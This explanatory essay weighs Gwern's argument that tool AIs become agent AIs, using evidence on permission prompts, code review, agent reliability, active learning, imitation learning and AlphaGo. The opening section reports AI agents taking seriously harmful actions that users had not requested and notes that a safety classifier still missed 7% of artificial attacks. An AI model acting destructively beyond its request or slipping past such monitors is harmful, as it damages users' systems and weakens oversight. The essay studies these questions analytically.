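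Testers refused dangerous commands only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The classifier blocked 89%, including 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers caught 6 that the classifier had let through, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943.

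The testers were working on a made-up project, and approving a bad command had no consequences for them. A programmer might take more care with their own company's database. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Its evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but is weaker because people chose which mode to use and an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier still missed 7% of artificial attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it.

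On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Large companies could still choose for themselves, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other apps. This is very close to what Gwern predicted, and it happened for the reasons he gave: human reviewers caused delay and caught few mistakes. But an automatic reviewer has taken the human's place, and it hands control back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

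People are much more demanding about larger decisions. When Claude presents plans for approval, users reject 39% of them. Reviewing a plan lets users say what they want, which they know better than the agent does, whereas with a permission prompt they have to spot a rare danger in the middle of other work.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change goes in. This review is a human-in-the-loop step that existed long before AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what happened to this step at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools.

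He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of pull requests.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
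| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The first row shows a rise to 2.09 times the earlier level, but AI did not necessarily cause all of it. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods underestimate AI's effect because they treat the company's rapid growth in early 2026 as a general trend. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to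 use them, so the true effect remains uncertain.

Human review at the company increased, but by less than the number of pull requests. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. If the figures for volume and review share have the same starting point, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

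The chief technology officer had asked for more output, which also led to less human checking. A business can therefore move towards agents by producing more than its staff can read, even if it never intended to remove people from the loop.

This did not obviously harm the company. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures are rough and would miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain years later. The company was also unusually well suited to AI. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in its newer code, but by only about 12% in code from before 2022, an increase that could be due to chance.

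### More code, but few more products

A pull request is still an intermediate product. Customers want software that works, and a firm must also decide what to build, test it, release it and persuade people to use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to see how much of the gain from AI remained at later stages of this process. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, and compared their output before and after adoption.

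Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few lines of code, raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. However, according to MIT Sloan's account of the paper, developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for the latest tools alone, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

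As Demirer and colleagues explain it, human work holds back the rest of the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, firms raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 0.25%, because they need both. A standard formula in economics shows what this means for output:

Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

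Here Y is output, A is AI effort, H is human effort and σ is the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. If A and H both start at 1, tripling A raises output by about 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but as with Amdahl's law, scarce human effort limits how much output can grow.

Gwern could accept all of this and reply that firms will now try to automate the human part, so the limit applies only while the work needs people. The strength of that reply depends on what the people are doing. A firm can replace people who mostly click "approve" with a classifier, as Anthropic did, but it can't replace people who work out what customers need until an agent becomes good at that.

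The last stage of the chain may not depend on the developers. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. Customers have limited time for apps, and removing a firm's reviewers would not give them more. The study is limited because developers who adopt AI may differ from others in ways that matching cannot correct, and because projects begun with the newest agents may not have had time to reach a release.

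The gains are also hard to find in company profits. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents said AI had added something to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) had reported 39% in the previous year's survey, so the share hardly changed while large firms were rapidly adopting agents. The share of firms that attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its effect significant stayed at about 6%. Yet 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

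Flat profits are weak evidence against Gwern's argument. If all firms in a market adopt the same agents, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, and a firm that held back could still lose business. Firms may also need time to rearrange work around the technology. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. They reported few layoffs but less hiring. Even so, Gwern's argument implies that firms using agents will eventually pull ahead of the rest, and McKinsey's figures show no sign of that yet.

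### Why people still step in

One reason to keep a person involved is that agents become less reliable as tasks get longer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the tasks took people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

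For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and the 80% horizon at about 3 hours. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Even so, the difference between the two figures shows how quickly the length of a task shrinks when a buyer wants better odds. A curve of the kind METR uses has the form

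p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls. With h at 16 hours and 80% success at 3 hours, β is about 0.83. The same curve would give 95% success on tasks of about half an hour, and 99% only on tasks of under four minutes. These last two figures stretch the curve well beyond what the data can support, but they suggest why a firm might trust an agent with a short job and check its work on a long one.

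The break-even rule for review gives the same result in money. Suppose an agent fails at 20% of three-hour tasks, and a reviewer who costs $200 a task catches every failure. Review then saves money if the average failure would cost more than $1,000. In much professional work, a failed three-hour task could easily cost that much.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own research staff, who use agents about as heavily as anyone. It reports that by mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that a classifier judged successful and that would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours.

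This figure counts only successes, and excludes cases where the classifier could not tell what had happened. Researchers might have intervened because the agent needed help, or because they had changed their minds about what they wanted. If every task with an intervention needed it, an agent running alone would have completed fewer than half of the successful tasks, but if many of the interventions were optional, it could have completed well over half. OpenAI also found that success rates generally rose between January and July, so the need for help with a task of a given length may be falling. But researchers were also giving agents longer and harder tasks, which bring new reasons to intervene. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced, and people still set the research priorities.

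At Anthropic, people have become the slowest part of the process. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, employees' agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now spend time on what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of their agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that, in the same study, the share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring, and agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person.

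If agents never had to wait, the same sessions could finish up to five times faster. Some of the waiting probably does little harm, because the person is asleep or busy with another agent. In other cases, the person has yet to decide what to do next, and the agent could not safely make that decision alone. But when an agent is waiting only for permission to continue, its owner has a strong incentive to let it go ahead.

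## Why would the power to act make an AI learn better?

An owner might let an agent act on its own just to save time, even if it were no smarter than a tool. Gwern's second argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which he considers more important, is that agents will be smarter. He expects this because agents can make choices about learning and computing that a tool's makers have to fix in advance. If he is right, even a buyer who only wants good advice has a reason to prefer an agent.

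### The levels of action

Gwern sorts these choices into levels, from those deep inside a calculation to those that affect the outside world.

| Level | What the system chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within a computation | Which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, when to consult a memory | Attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most |
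| Within training | Which examples to train on next, how large an adjustment to make | A program that learns when to speed up or slow down another program's training |
| Choice of data | Which new examples to have labelled or collected | A classifier that asks for cat photographs because nearly all it has are dogs |
| Design of the network | The number and kind of layers, and other settings | A program that proposes network designs and tests them |
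| The outside world | What to do next, and therefore what to observe next | A robot that improves its grip by trying to pick things up |

He illustrates the levels with image classifiers. One that uses attention should do better than one that doesn't, one that picks its training pictures should do better than one that gets random pictures, and one that can search the web for the most informative pictures should do better still. He cites dozens of papers, but most cover only one technique each, so they are good evidence that each kind of choice can help and weaker evidence that one system could combine the gains.

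Gwern admits that systems with these extra choices are harder to build and may need much more computing power to train. They can also need more data, because the parts that make the choices have to learn too. He expects the advantages to outweigh these drawbacks as datasets and computing power grow and tasks become harder and more valuable.

### Choosing which examples to label

Gwern's clearest case is active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which data to have labelled or collected next. A learner gains very little from most examples, because it already gets them right or because they are far from the boundary it is trying to find.

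Suppose a chemical is harmless below a certain dose and harmful above it. Doses run from 0 to 1, and a laboratory can test any dose. A learner wants to find the threshold to within e.

If the laboratory tests n random doses, the learner can put the threshold at the lowest dose that proved harmful. Its error exceeds e only if no test fell in the stretch of width e just above the true threshold. The chance of that is (1 − e)^n, or about exp(−en). To keep this chance below d, the learner needs

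n ≥ ln(1/d) / e

With e at 0.001 and d at 0.05, for 95% confidence, this comes to about 3,000 tests.

If the learner can choose the doses, it can use binary search. It tests 0.5 first, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result. Each test halves the range that could contain the threshold, so ten tests narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original size. The advantage grows with the precision required. Finding the threshold to within a millionth would take about 3 million random tests but only 20 chosen ones.

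Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), considers a learner that can't create its own examples and has to choose from a collection of unlabelled ones. It would still need about 3,000 examples, but would need labels for only 12. This is very useful when examples are easy to get and labels are expensive, as when a radiologist has to read each scan, but it saves little when examples are hard to get.

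Binary search is also fragile, because one wrong label permanently sends it into the wrong half of the range. If each test has a 5% chance of giving the wrong result, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The learner can repeat each test three times and take the majority result, which raises the chance to about 93% if the errors are independent. That takes 30 tests, still a small fraction of 3,000.

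A small change to the problem removes almost all of the advantage. Suppose only a narrow band of doses is harmful, and it could lie in any of 1,000 places, each 0.001 wide. A harmless result rules out one place and gives no hint about where to look next, so a test can't halve the remaining possibilities. Dasgupta showed that any method of choosing tests must check about half of the places to have an even chance of finding the band. He found the same difficulty in two dimensions when the boundary is a straight line that may cut only a thin slice from a circle of data.

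If the harmful band covers a tenth of the range, however, the learner will hit it after ten random tests on average. It can then find both edges by binary search, with about ten more tests each. The benefit of choosing data therefore depends on how rare the important cases are. Fraud, uncommon side effects and unusual engine faults are rare, like the narrow band, so a learner may need a person to supply the first example.

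How typical the bad cases are depends on what one measures. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) judge each class of problems by its hardest target. They report that, by this standard, active learning offers essentially no gain for most classes of interest to theorists when labels contain no errors. But Hanneke (2012) had already proved in *Activized Learning* that any ordinary learning method can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels for every target that isn't trivial. The results are compatible because, for a particular band of doses, finding the first harmful one takes a fixed number of tests, however precisely the learner must then locate the edges. In Dasgupta's bad case, the band narrows as the required precision increases, so the search for it never becomes a small share of the tests.

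The theory has become more favourable to Gwern's argument since he made it, especially for data with errors. Hanneke and Yang had shown that active learning always needs fewer labels under a standard assumption that limits how many examples have labels close to a coin toss. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proves without such an assumption that the main term in the number of labels is always smaller for active learning, by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available rule. If the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, the main term is about a twentieth as large, up to a constant factor.

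A twentyfold reduction could easily decide which of two firms releases a product first, but it is much smaller than the reduction from 3,000 to 10. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that people usually see reductions of that kind only for fairly simple classes of rules and favourable kinds of error. Gwern himself describes the threshold as a toy problem.

### Mistakes that compound

Fixed data also cause problems when a system must take many steps in a row. Gwern gives the example of a "ladder" in Go, a long series of forced moves in which one player chases stones that usually cannot escape. Good players see the outcome in advance and rarely play out a losing ladder, so records of their games contain few examples. A program that has only learned to copy those players can make serious mistakes when an opponent starts one.

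Imitation learning means learning by copying a record of an expert's behaviour. For example, a car might learn from recordings of good drivers. Good drivers stay in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain little about what to do when two wheels are on the grass. If the car drifts off the road, the situation is unfamiliar and it is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple derivation. Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step and T the number of steps, and assume that the first mistake ruins every step from then on. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1), and it costs T − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is therefore

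Te + (T − 1)e(1 − e) + … + e(1 − e)^(T−1)

This sum is never more than eT² and never more than T. The table compares it with eT, the loss when the system recovers from every mistake at once and so loses only one step each time.

| | T = 100, e = 0.01 | T = 100, e = 0.001 | T = 200, e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, eT² | 100 steps | 10 steps | 40 steps |
| Expected loss if the first mistake ruins the rest | 37 steps | 4.9 steps | 18.8 steps |
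| Expected loss if the system recovers at once, eT | 1 step | 0.1 steps | 0.2 steps |

A system that is right 99% of the time can therefore lose over a third of a 100-step task. In the last two columns, doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the loss.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Developers first train the system on an expert's runs. They then let the system act, and the expert marks the right action for each situation it reached. The developers add these corrections to the data, train the system again and repeat the process, so the data gradually comes to include the situations that the system's own mistakes lead to. In their tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed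 earlier methods.

They proved that the loss under DAgger is of order uTe, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could always get the car back on the road within three steps, u would be about 3, and the loss in the first column would be about 3 steps instead of 37. If a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, no later action helps, so u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

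For over a decade this looked like a strong theoretical reason to let a learner act while it is still learning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argued that the advantage was much smaller than people had thought. They measured error as the share of complete runs that contain any mistake, which they call a trajectory-level distance. If that share is p, the loss over T steps is at most pT. When mistakes occur independently at 1% of steps, 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one, so the loss may be large. But if the mistakes all fall in 1% of the runs, the loss is at most 1 step, as with DAgger.

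Foster and colleagues proved that a standard way of training keeps p low. It penalises the system according to how little probability it gave to the expert's actual action, which is also how developers first train language models. For n recorded runs and N candidate policies (rules for choosing actions), the loss is, with probability at least 1 − d, no more than

8T × ln(2N/d) / n

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 recorded runs, 100 steps and d at 0.05, the limit is about 0.85 steps. It grows in proportion to T, not its square. They also proved that no method that lets the system act and ask for corrections can improve on this growth on every problem of this kind.

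The result requires that the expert always do the same thing in the same situation, that one of the candidates match the expert exactly, and that the system use the same learned parameters at every step, as nearly all modern systems do. When Foster and colleagues varied the length of a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the copies noticeably worse. Longer sequences did make them worse in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, because they required a more complicated rule. Foster and colleagues leave open what happens when no candidate matches the expert, which is probably common outside the laboratory. They expect that letting a system interact will still help with many practical problems.

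Robots are a harder case. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle, a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in systems that settle down by themselves after a disturbance. In their simulations, more elaborate imitators, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, avoided most of the problem, as did training on recordings of the expert in a wide enough variety of situations. But they also showed that among systems where small disturbances can grow by themselves, there are some that no method can learn to control safely from the expert's recordings alone.

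Compounding error is a weaker argument against tools than Gwern's use of it suggests. A tool that answers one question at a time has T = 1, so eT² and eT both equal e. The problem affects systems that take many steps, including any that write a long proof or program one piece at a time. It is a good reason to let a system practise if it is going to act, but a weak reason to think that a system that only gives advice will give worse advice. Developers can also collect corrections while a person does the acting. If drivers follow a navigation program's directions and an expert later marks the bad ones, the program learns about the situations its own advice leads to without driving the car.

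### Why experiments reveal more than records

Some questions can't be answered from a record of what happened, however long it is. Suppose a health app records only whether people took a certain tablet each day and whether they had a headache. They took the tablet on half of the days, and had headaches on 80% of those days and 20% of the others.

A tablet might cause headaches. Or headaches might come first, on half of all days, and lead people to take the tablet on 80% of headache days and 20% of other days. Either way, the record would show both the tablet and a headache on 40% of days, only the tablet on 10%, only a headache on 10% and neither on 40%. Even a million more days of the same record would not show which explanation is right.

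An experiment would quickly show whether the tablet causes headaches. The researchers pick 50 days at random and have people take the tablet on those days, whether or not they have a headache. They should see about 40 headaches if the tablet causes them and about 25 if it has no effect. A difference that large would very rarely arise by chance.

Simchowitz and colleagues used a similar idea in their proof. They constructed two physical systems, each with its own expert controller, that a learner cannot reliably tell apart using only recordings of the expert. A controller that copies the expert well will make at least one of the systems go out of control. The learner needs to know how the system reacts to actions the expert did not take.

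This limits what an AI can learn from fixed observations, but a fixed dataset may include the results of experiments, or other clues such as the time of day when each headache began. The AI also need not perform the experiment itself. Karnofsky's tool could print a recommendation to collect more data, and in medicine a doctor or an ethics committee would have to approve the trial anyway.

Leaving experiments to people mostly causes delay, since someone has to approve and carry out each round. But a system can often need fewer rounds if it runs more tests in each. In the example of the harmful dose, binary search takes ten rounds of one test. The learner could instead request 31 evenly spaced tests at once, dividing the range into 32 parts, and then another 31 within the part that contains the threshold. This reaches the same precision with 62 tests and only two approvals. People can therefore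 stay in charge of data collection with fairly little loss when tests are cheap and can run in parallel. They lose much more when each test is expensive or takes weeks and the next one depends on its result.

Gwern also argues that acting helps a system find rare successes. He imagines a dataset of random robot-arm movements that contains no successful grip, so a tool would have nothing to learn from. Suppose a grip takes ten correct movements in a row, with ten options for each. A random sequence would then succeed once in 10 billion attempts on average. A robot that gets a signal after each correct movement can find the sequence one step at a time, in 100 attempts or fewer.

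The agent's advantage here depends on the signal. Without it, the robot would also search blindly, and Gwern concedes that in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, a program that explores at random might as well not be an agent. The dataset doesn't have to be random either, since an engineer can guide the arm by hand and record 50 successful grips. This matters a great deal for systems that learn from human writing, because people have already done a lot of exploring and their records contain the successes.

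### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best historical evidence for Gwern's view is AlphaGo, a Go program made by Google's DeepMind laboratory. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described it in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They first trained a network to predict a human player's next move, using 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server. It was right 57% of the time. This stage was supervised learning from a fixed dataset, so in Gwern's terms the network was a tool.

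In the next stage, the network played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards moves that led to wins. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

Self-play also supplied better data for another network, which estimated who was winning. When DeepMind trained that network on whole human games, it largely memorised the results, because positions from the same game are so similar. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and it did almost as well on new positions as on the ones it had trained on. The finished program combined the networks with a search through possible continuations. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

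Much of AlphaGo's strength came from searching ahead. Without search, the network trained to imitate human moves only played like a good amateur. That network was still better at suggesting moves to search than the one improved through self-play, which Silver and colleagues thought was because people consider a wider variety of promising moves. Gwern's claim that self-play raised AlphaGo from professional to superhuman level therefore overstates what both imitation and self-play contributed.

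AlphaGo Zero gave a cleaner comparison. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) started with a network that played at random and trained it without any human games. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. They also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

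This test compares learning by acting with learning from records about as directly as possible, and acting won easily. But the conditions were close to ideal, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, losing a game does almost no harm, and the rules determine who won. AlphaGo Zero completed about 19 games a second during those three days. No one can run drug trials or start companies at that rate, and a mistake in either may harm someone.

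AlphaGo Zero also didn't need any power to act outside the computer to become so strong. Its moves changed only a simulated board. After training it, DeepMind could have used it only to advise human players.

### The "trivial proof" that agents include tools

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only communicate, as a tool does, so it can match the tool where acting doesn't help and can do better where it does. Formally, the things a tool can do are a subset of the things an agent can do, and the highest score in a set can't be lower than the highest score in a subset of it.

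That is correct, but it allows for a tie. If someone asks whether a number is prime, a system that can calculate the answer gains nothing from also being able to send emails. Gwern accepts that a reader could agree with the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent. He needs the evidence on data, practice and experiments to show that agents are strictly better.

The proof also shows only that a good agent exists in the larger set. Developers have to find it by training, and a larger set is harder to search. In Foster and colleagues' formula, the loss is proportional to ln(2N/d), where N is the number of candidates. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million, with d still at 0.05, raises this term from 10.6 to 17.5, so developers need about 65% more recorded runs for the same guarantee. With a limited budget, they might get a better result from the smaller set. Gwern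 partly addresses this by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

A system that can act may not act in ways that help it learn. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem in which one situation would immediately reveal which of two policies the expert was following. The expert never enters that situation, so it doesn't appear in recordings of the expert. DAgger lets the learner act but has it practise the expert's behaviour, so the learner never enters the situation either and does as badly as plain copying. A method that deliberately visits the situation learns which policy the expert follows after a handful of attempts. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows that an agent can be able to take the actions it needs to learn from and still learn no more than a tool.

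Exploring also has a downside, because the system may do worse while it tries something new. Suppose its current method earns 0.8 points a day, and a new method is equally likely to earn 0.9 or 0.5. It takes 20 days to find out which. The new method earns 0.7 on average, so the trial loses an average of 20 × 0.1 = 2 points. Half of the time it reveals an improvement of 0.1 points a day, which is worth 0.05 a day on average, so the system needs 40 more days to make up the loss. If the job lasts less than 60 days, it is better not to try the new method. Gwern acknowledges this by assuming that the agent has a long enough future to make up for what it loses by exploring. That assumption is reasonable for a video website that can test changes on millions of viewers, but much less so for a power station or a patient, where one bad experiment may do more harm than all later improvements could make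 up for.

The proof also assumes that the tool and the agent are in the same situation, which Gwern doesn't mention. But people may treat them differently, so a system can sometimes do better because it has fewer options. For example, a hospital might give a system full access to patients' records if it can only read them, but refuse a system that could also change prescriptions. The agent could promise to behave like a tool, but the hospital would have to believe it.

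### Which levels involve agency?

A reader could accept most of Gwern's evidence and still object that much of it isn't about agents. Choosing which part of a picture to examine seems very different from choosing which bank account to empty. The three senses of agency help separate these cases.

| Level | Acts without approval | Training on consequences | Lasting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a computation | No: it affects only the calculation | Usually not: attention can be learned from fixed examples | No |
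| Within training | No: it affects only the network in training | Sometimes, if the program learns which adjustments work | Only for the training run |
| Choice of data | Only if it collects the data itself | Partly: each result affects the next request | Only until it has its answer |
| Design of the network | No: it tries out designs on a computer | Often, from how well earlier designs performed | Only for the search |
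| The outside world | Yes, unless a person approves each step | Usually | Often |

Attention involves choice only in a weak sense. The network calculates weights for different parts of its input, and developers can train it to do so on a fixed dataset, without rewarding it for what happens afterwards. Binary search chooses each test based on the last result, but it is a few lines of ordinary code that stops once it finds the threshold. A laboratory technician could follow the same procedure on paper. Neither method acts unsupervised in the world, so someone who rejects agents on safety grounds has no reason to give up either.

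The inner levels don't give agents much of a competitive advantage, because makers of tool AIs can use the same techniques. Network design is similar. A program may try thousands of designs and learn from the results, but the resulting classifier can still only label pictures.

Gwern argues that the levels form a continuum, with many layers between the core of an algorithm and the farthest part of the world, and no hard boundary between the algorithm and its environment. The more of these layers a system can model and control, the more it can do. He returns to Google Maps, which can make everyone's journey slower by sending each driver along the route that looks quickest. A tool that ignored its effect on traffic would give worse directions, so even toolmakers have a reason to account for the next layer.

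There is no sharp line between the levels at which a system can act, but developers can still choose where to stop. They can let a system control its own attention without giving it control of a bank account. The continuum only creates pressure to go further if each step outward brings a further gain. That isn't obvious for actions within a computation, since a system can improve its attention without access to the internet.

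A system can get data to learn from by choosing among examples it already has, searching the web for others, asking people for labels, or running experiments. Each method can provide information that the one before could not, and usually requires more freedom to act. A program that ranks chemical compounds for a chemist to test is a tool. If the laboratory connects it to a robot that makes and tests the compounds overnight, it becomes an agent. The laboratory has a good reason to do this, because the program will have more data to learn from by morning.

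## Did language models need agency to become capable?

The first stage of training a language model uses a fixed collection of human writing that the model does not choose. This method produced AI that could attempt almost any task a user could describe in writing, but it should have reached its limits early if tools learn much less well than agents, as Gwern argued. From late 2024, developers added large-scale reinforcement learning, and scores in mathematics and programming rose sharply. Language models are therefore evidence for both sides, and researchers still disagree about how much each stage of training contributed.

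### What prediction achieved by itself

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) described OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. The researchers tested the model by giving it a text that contained an instruction or a few worked examples and letting it continue. A prompt might list three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word for the model to translate. The parameters did not change during a test. GPT-3's answers were sometimes nearly as good as those of systems trained for a single task, and people had difficulty telling its news articles from human ones, but it still struggled on some tests.

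GPT-3 was not an agent in any of the three senses. It learned from a fixed dataset, it only produced text, and it had no goal that lasted from one request to the next. Its breadth is strong evidence that a system can become widely capable without training on the consequences of its outputs. It is weaker evidence that learning by prediction works better than learning by acting, because OpenAI compared GPT-3 with other language models and not with an agent trained with the same computing power.

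The computer scientist Boaz Barak turned this into a general argument in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). He cannot carry a 300-kilogram load by himself, as the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can, but he could with a forklift. The strength belongs to the driver and the machine together. In the same way, a model that predicts text can supply intelligence to a person or another program that uses it. Barak concluded that intelligence and agency are separate properties, and that an AI can have a great deal of intelligence and almost no agency.

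He expected most of a system's capability to come from prediction, for a practical reason. Training a large model takes an enormous number of small adjustments, and developers could never make that many if the system had to act and wait for a reward each time. He estimated that the predictor would account for 99.9% of the computing power in a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, with further training and instructions adding only a little.

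Replying to a reader who sent him Gwern's essay, Barak agreed that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he did not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. He thought that tools and agents would specialise, with static predictors providing the intelligence and agents using it. Another commenter replied that developers can easily turn a predictor into an agent and are under competitive pressure to do so. Barak had already accepted that this is easy, so he and Gwern disagree mainly about where intelligence comes from.

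A training stage's share of computing power may differ greatly from its contribution to what a model can do. A pilot may have spent fifteen years at school and one year learning to fly, but could not fly a plane without that one year. The 99.9% figure is also out of date as a guide to good practice. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between prediction and reinforcement learning in small models. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% in a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% in one with 680 million. GPT-3 was over 250 times larger than the second model, so the trend may not continue to that size. Even if reinforcement learning took 28%, prediction would still take most of the budget.

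### Learning to experiment from a fixed record

Even a long record of when someone had headaches and took tablets cannot always show which causes which, while an experiment can. But a system might learn from a fixed record how to experiment, and then use that skill in a new situation. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

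Lampinen and colleagues simulated systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables influenced others. The links and their strengths changed with every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and recorded what happened to the rest. It then received the name of one variable and chose the action that would raise that variable most. The researchers trained a network only to copy the expert's recorded actions. In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly.

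Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act for itself in systems where the strongest influence on E came from D or passed through it. The network experimented on each variable as the expert had done, and when its task was to raise E, it earned close to the highest possible reward. It could have done fairly well with a crude rule, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E. They compared its choices with four such rules, and the network matched the expert's choices significantly better than any of the rules did.

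A harder version had ten variables, and a signal marked the five that mattered in each episode. The network learned to experiment on the marked variables and ignore the others, even for combinations that had not appeared in training.

The last test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, one feature (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the model could alter objects to find out which one mattered. The prompt contained four worked examples involving two of the features. Chinchilla could then identify the third, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

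These results weaken the claim that a system must practise experimenting to learn how to do it. Experiments were still necessary, because the network had to intervene during the test, not just watch. The training record also contained the expert's experiments, just as text from the internet contains the results of experiments done by other people.

The simulated systems were small and tidy, and Lampinen and colleagues expect training by interaction to produce more reliable strategies. But the study suggests that a tool AI could learn from a fixed dataset to propose good experiments and leave a person to carry them out.

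### How reinforcement learning on checkable problems works

Training a model to predict text rewards it for writing what a person would probably have written, including plausible mistakes. In mathematics and programming, developers can instead reward it for being right. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs its code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

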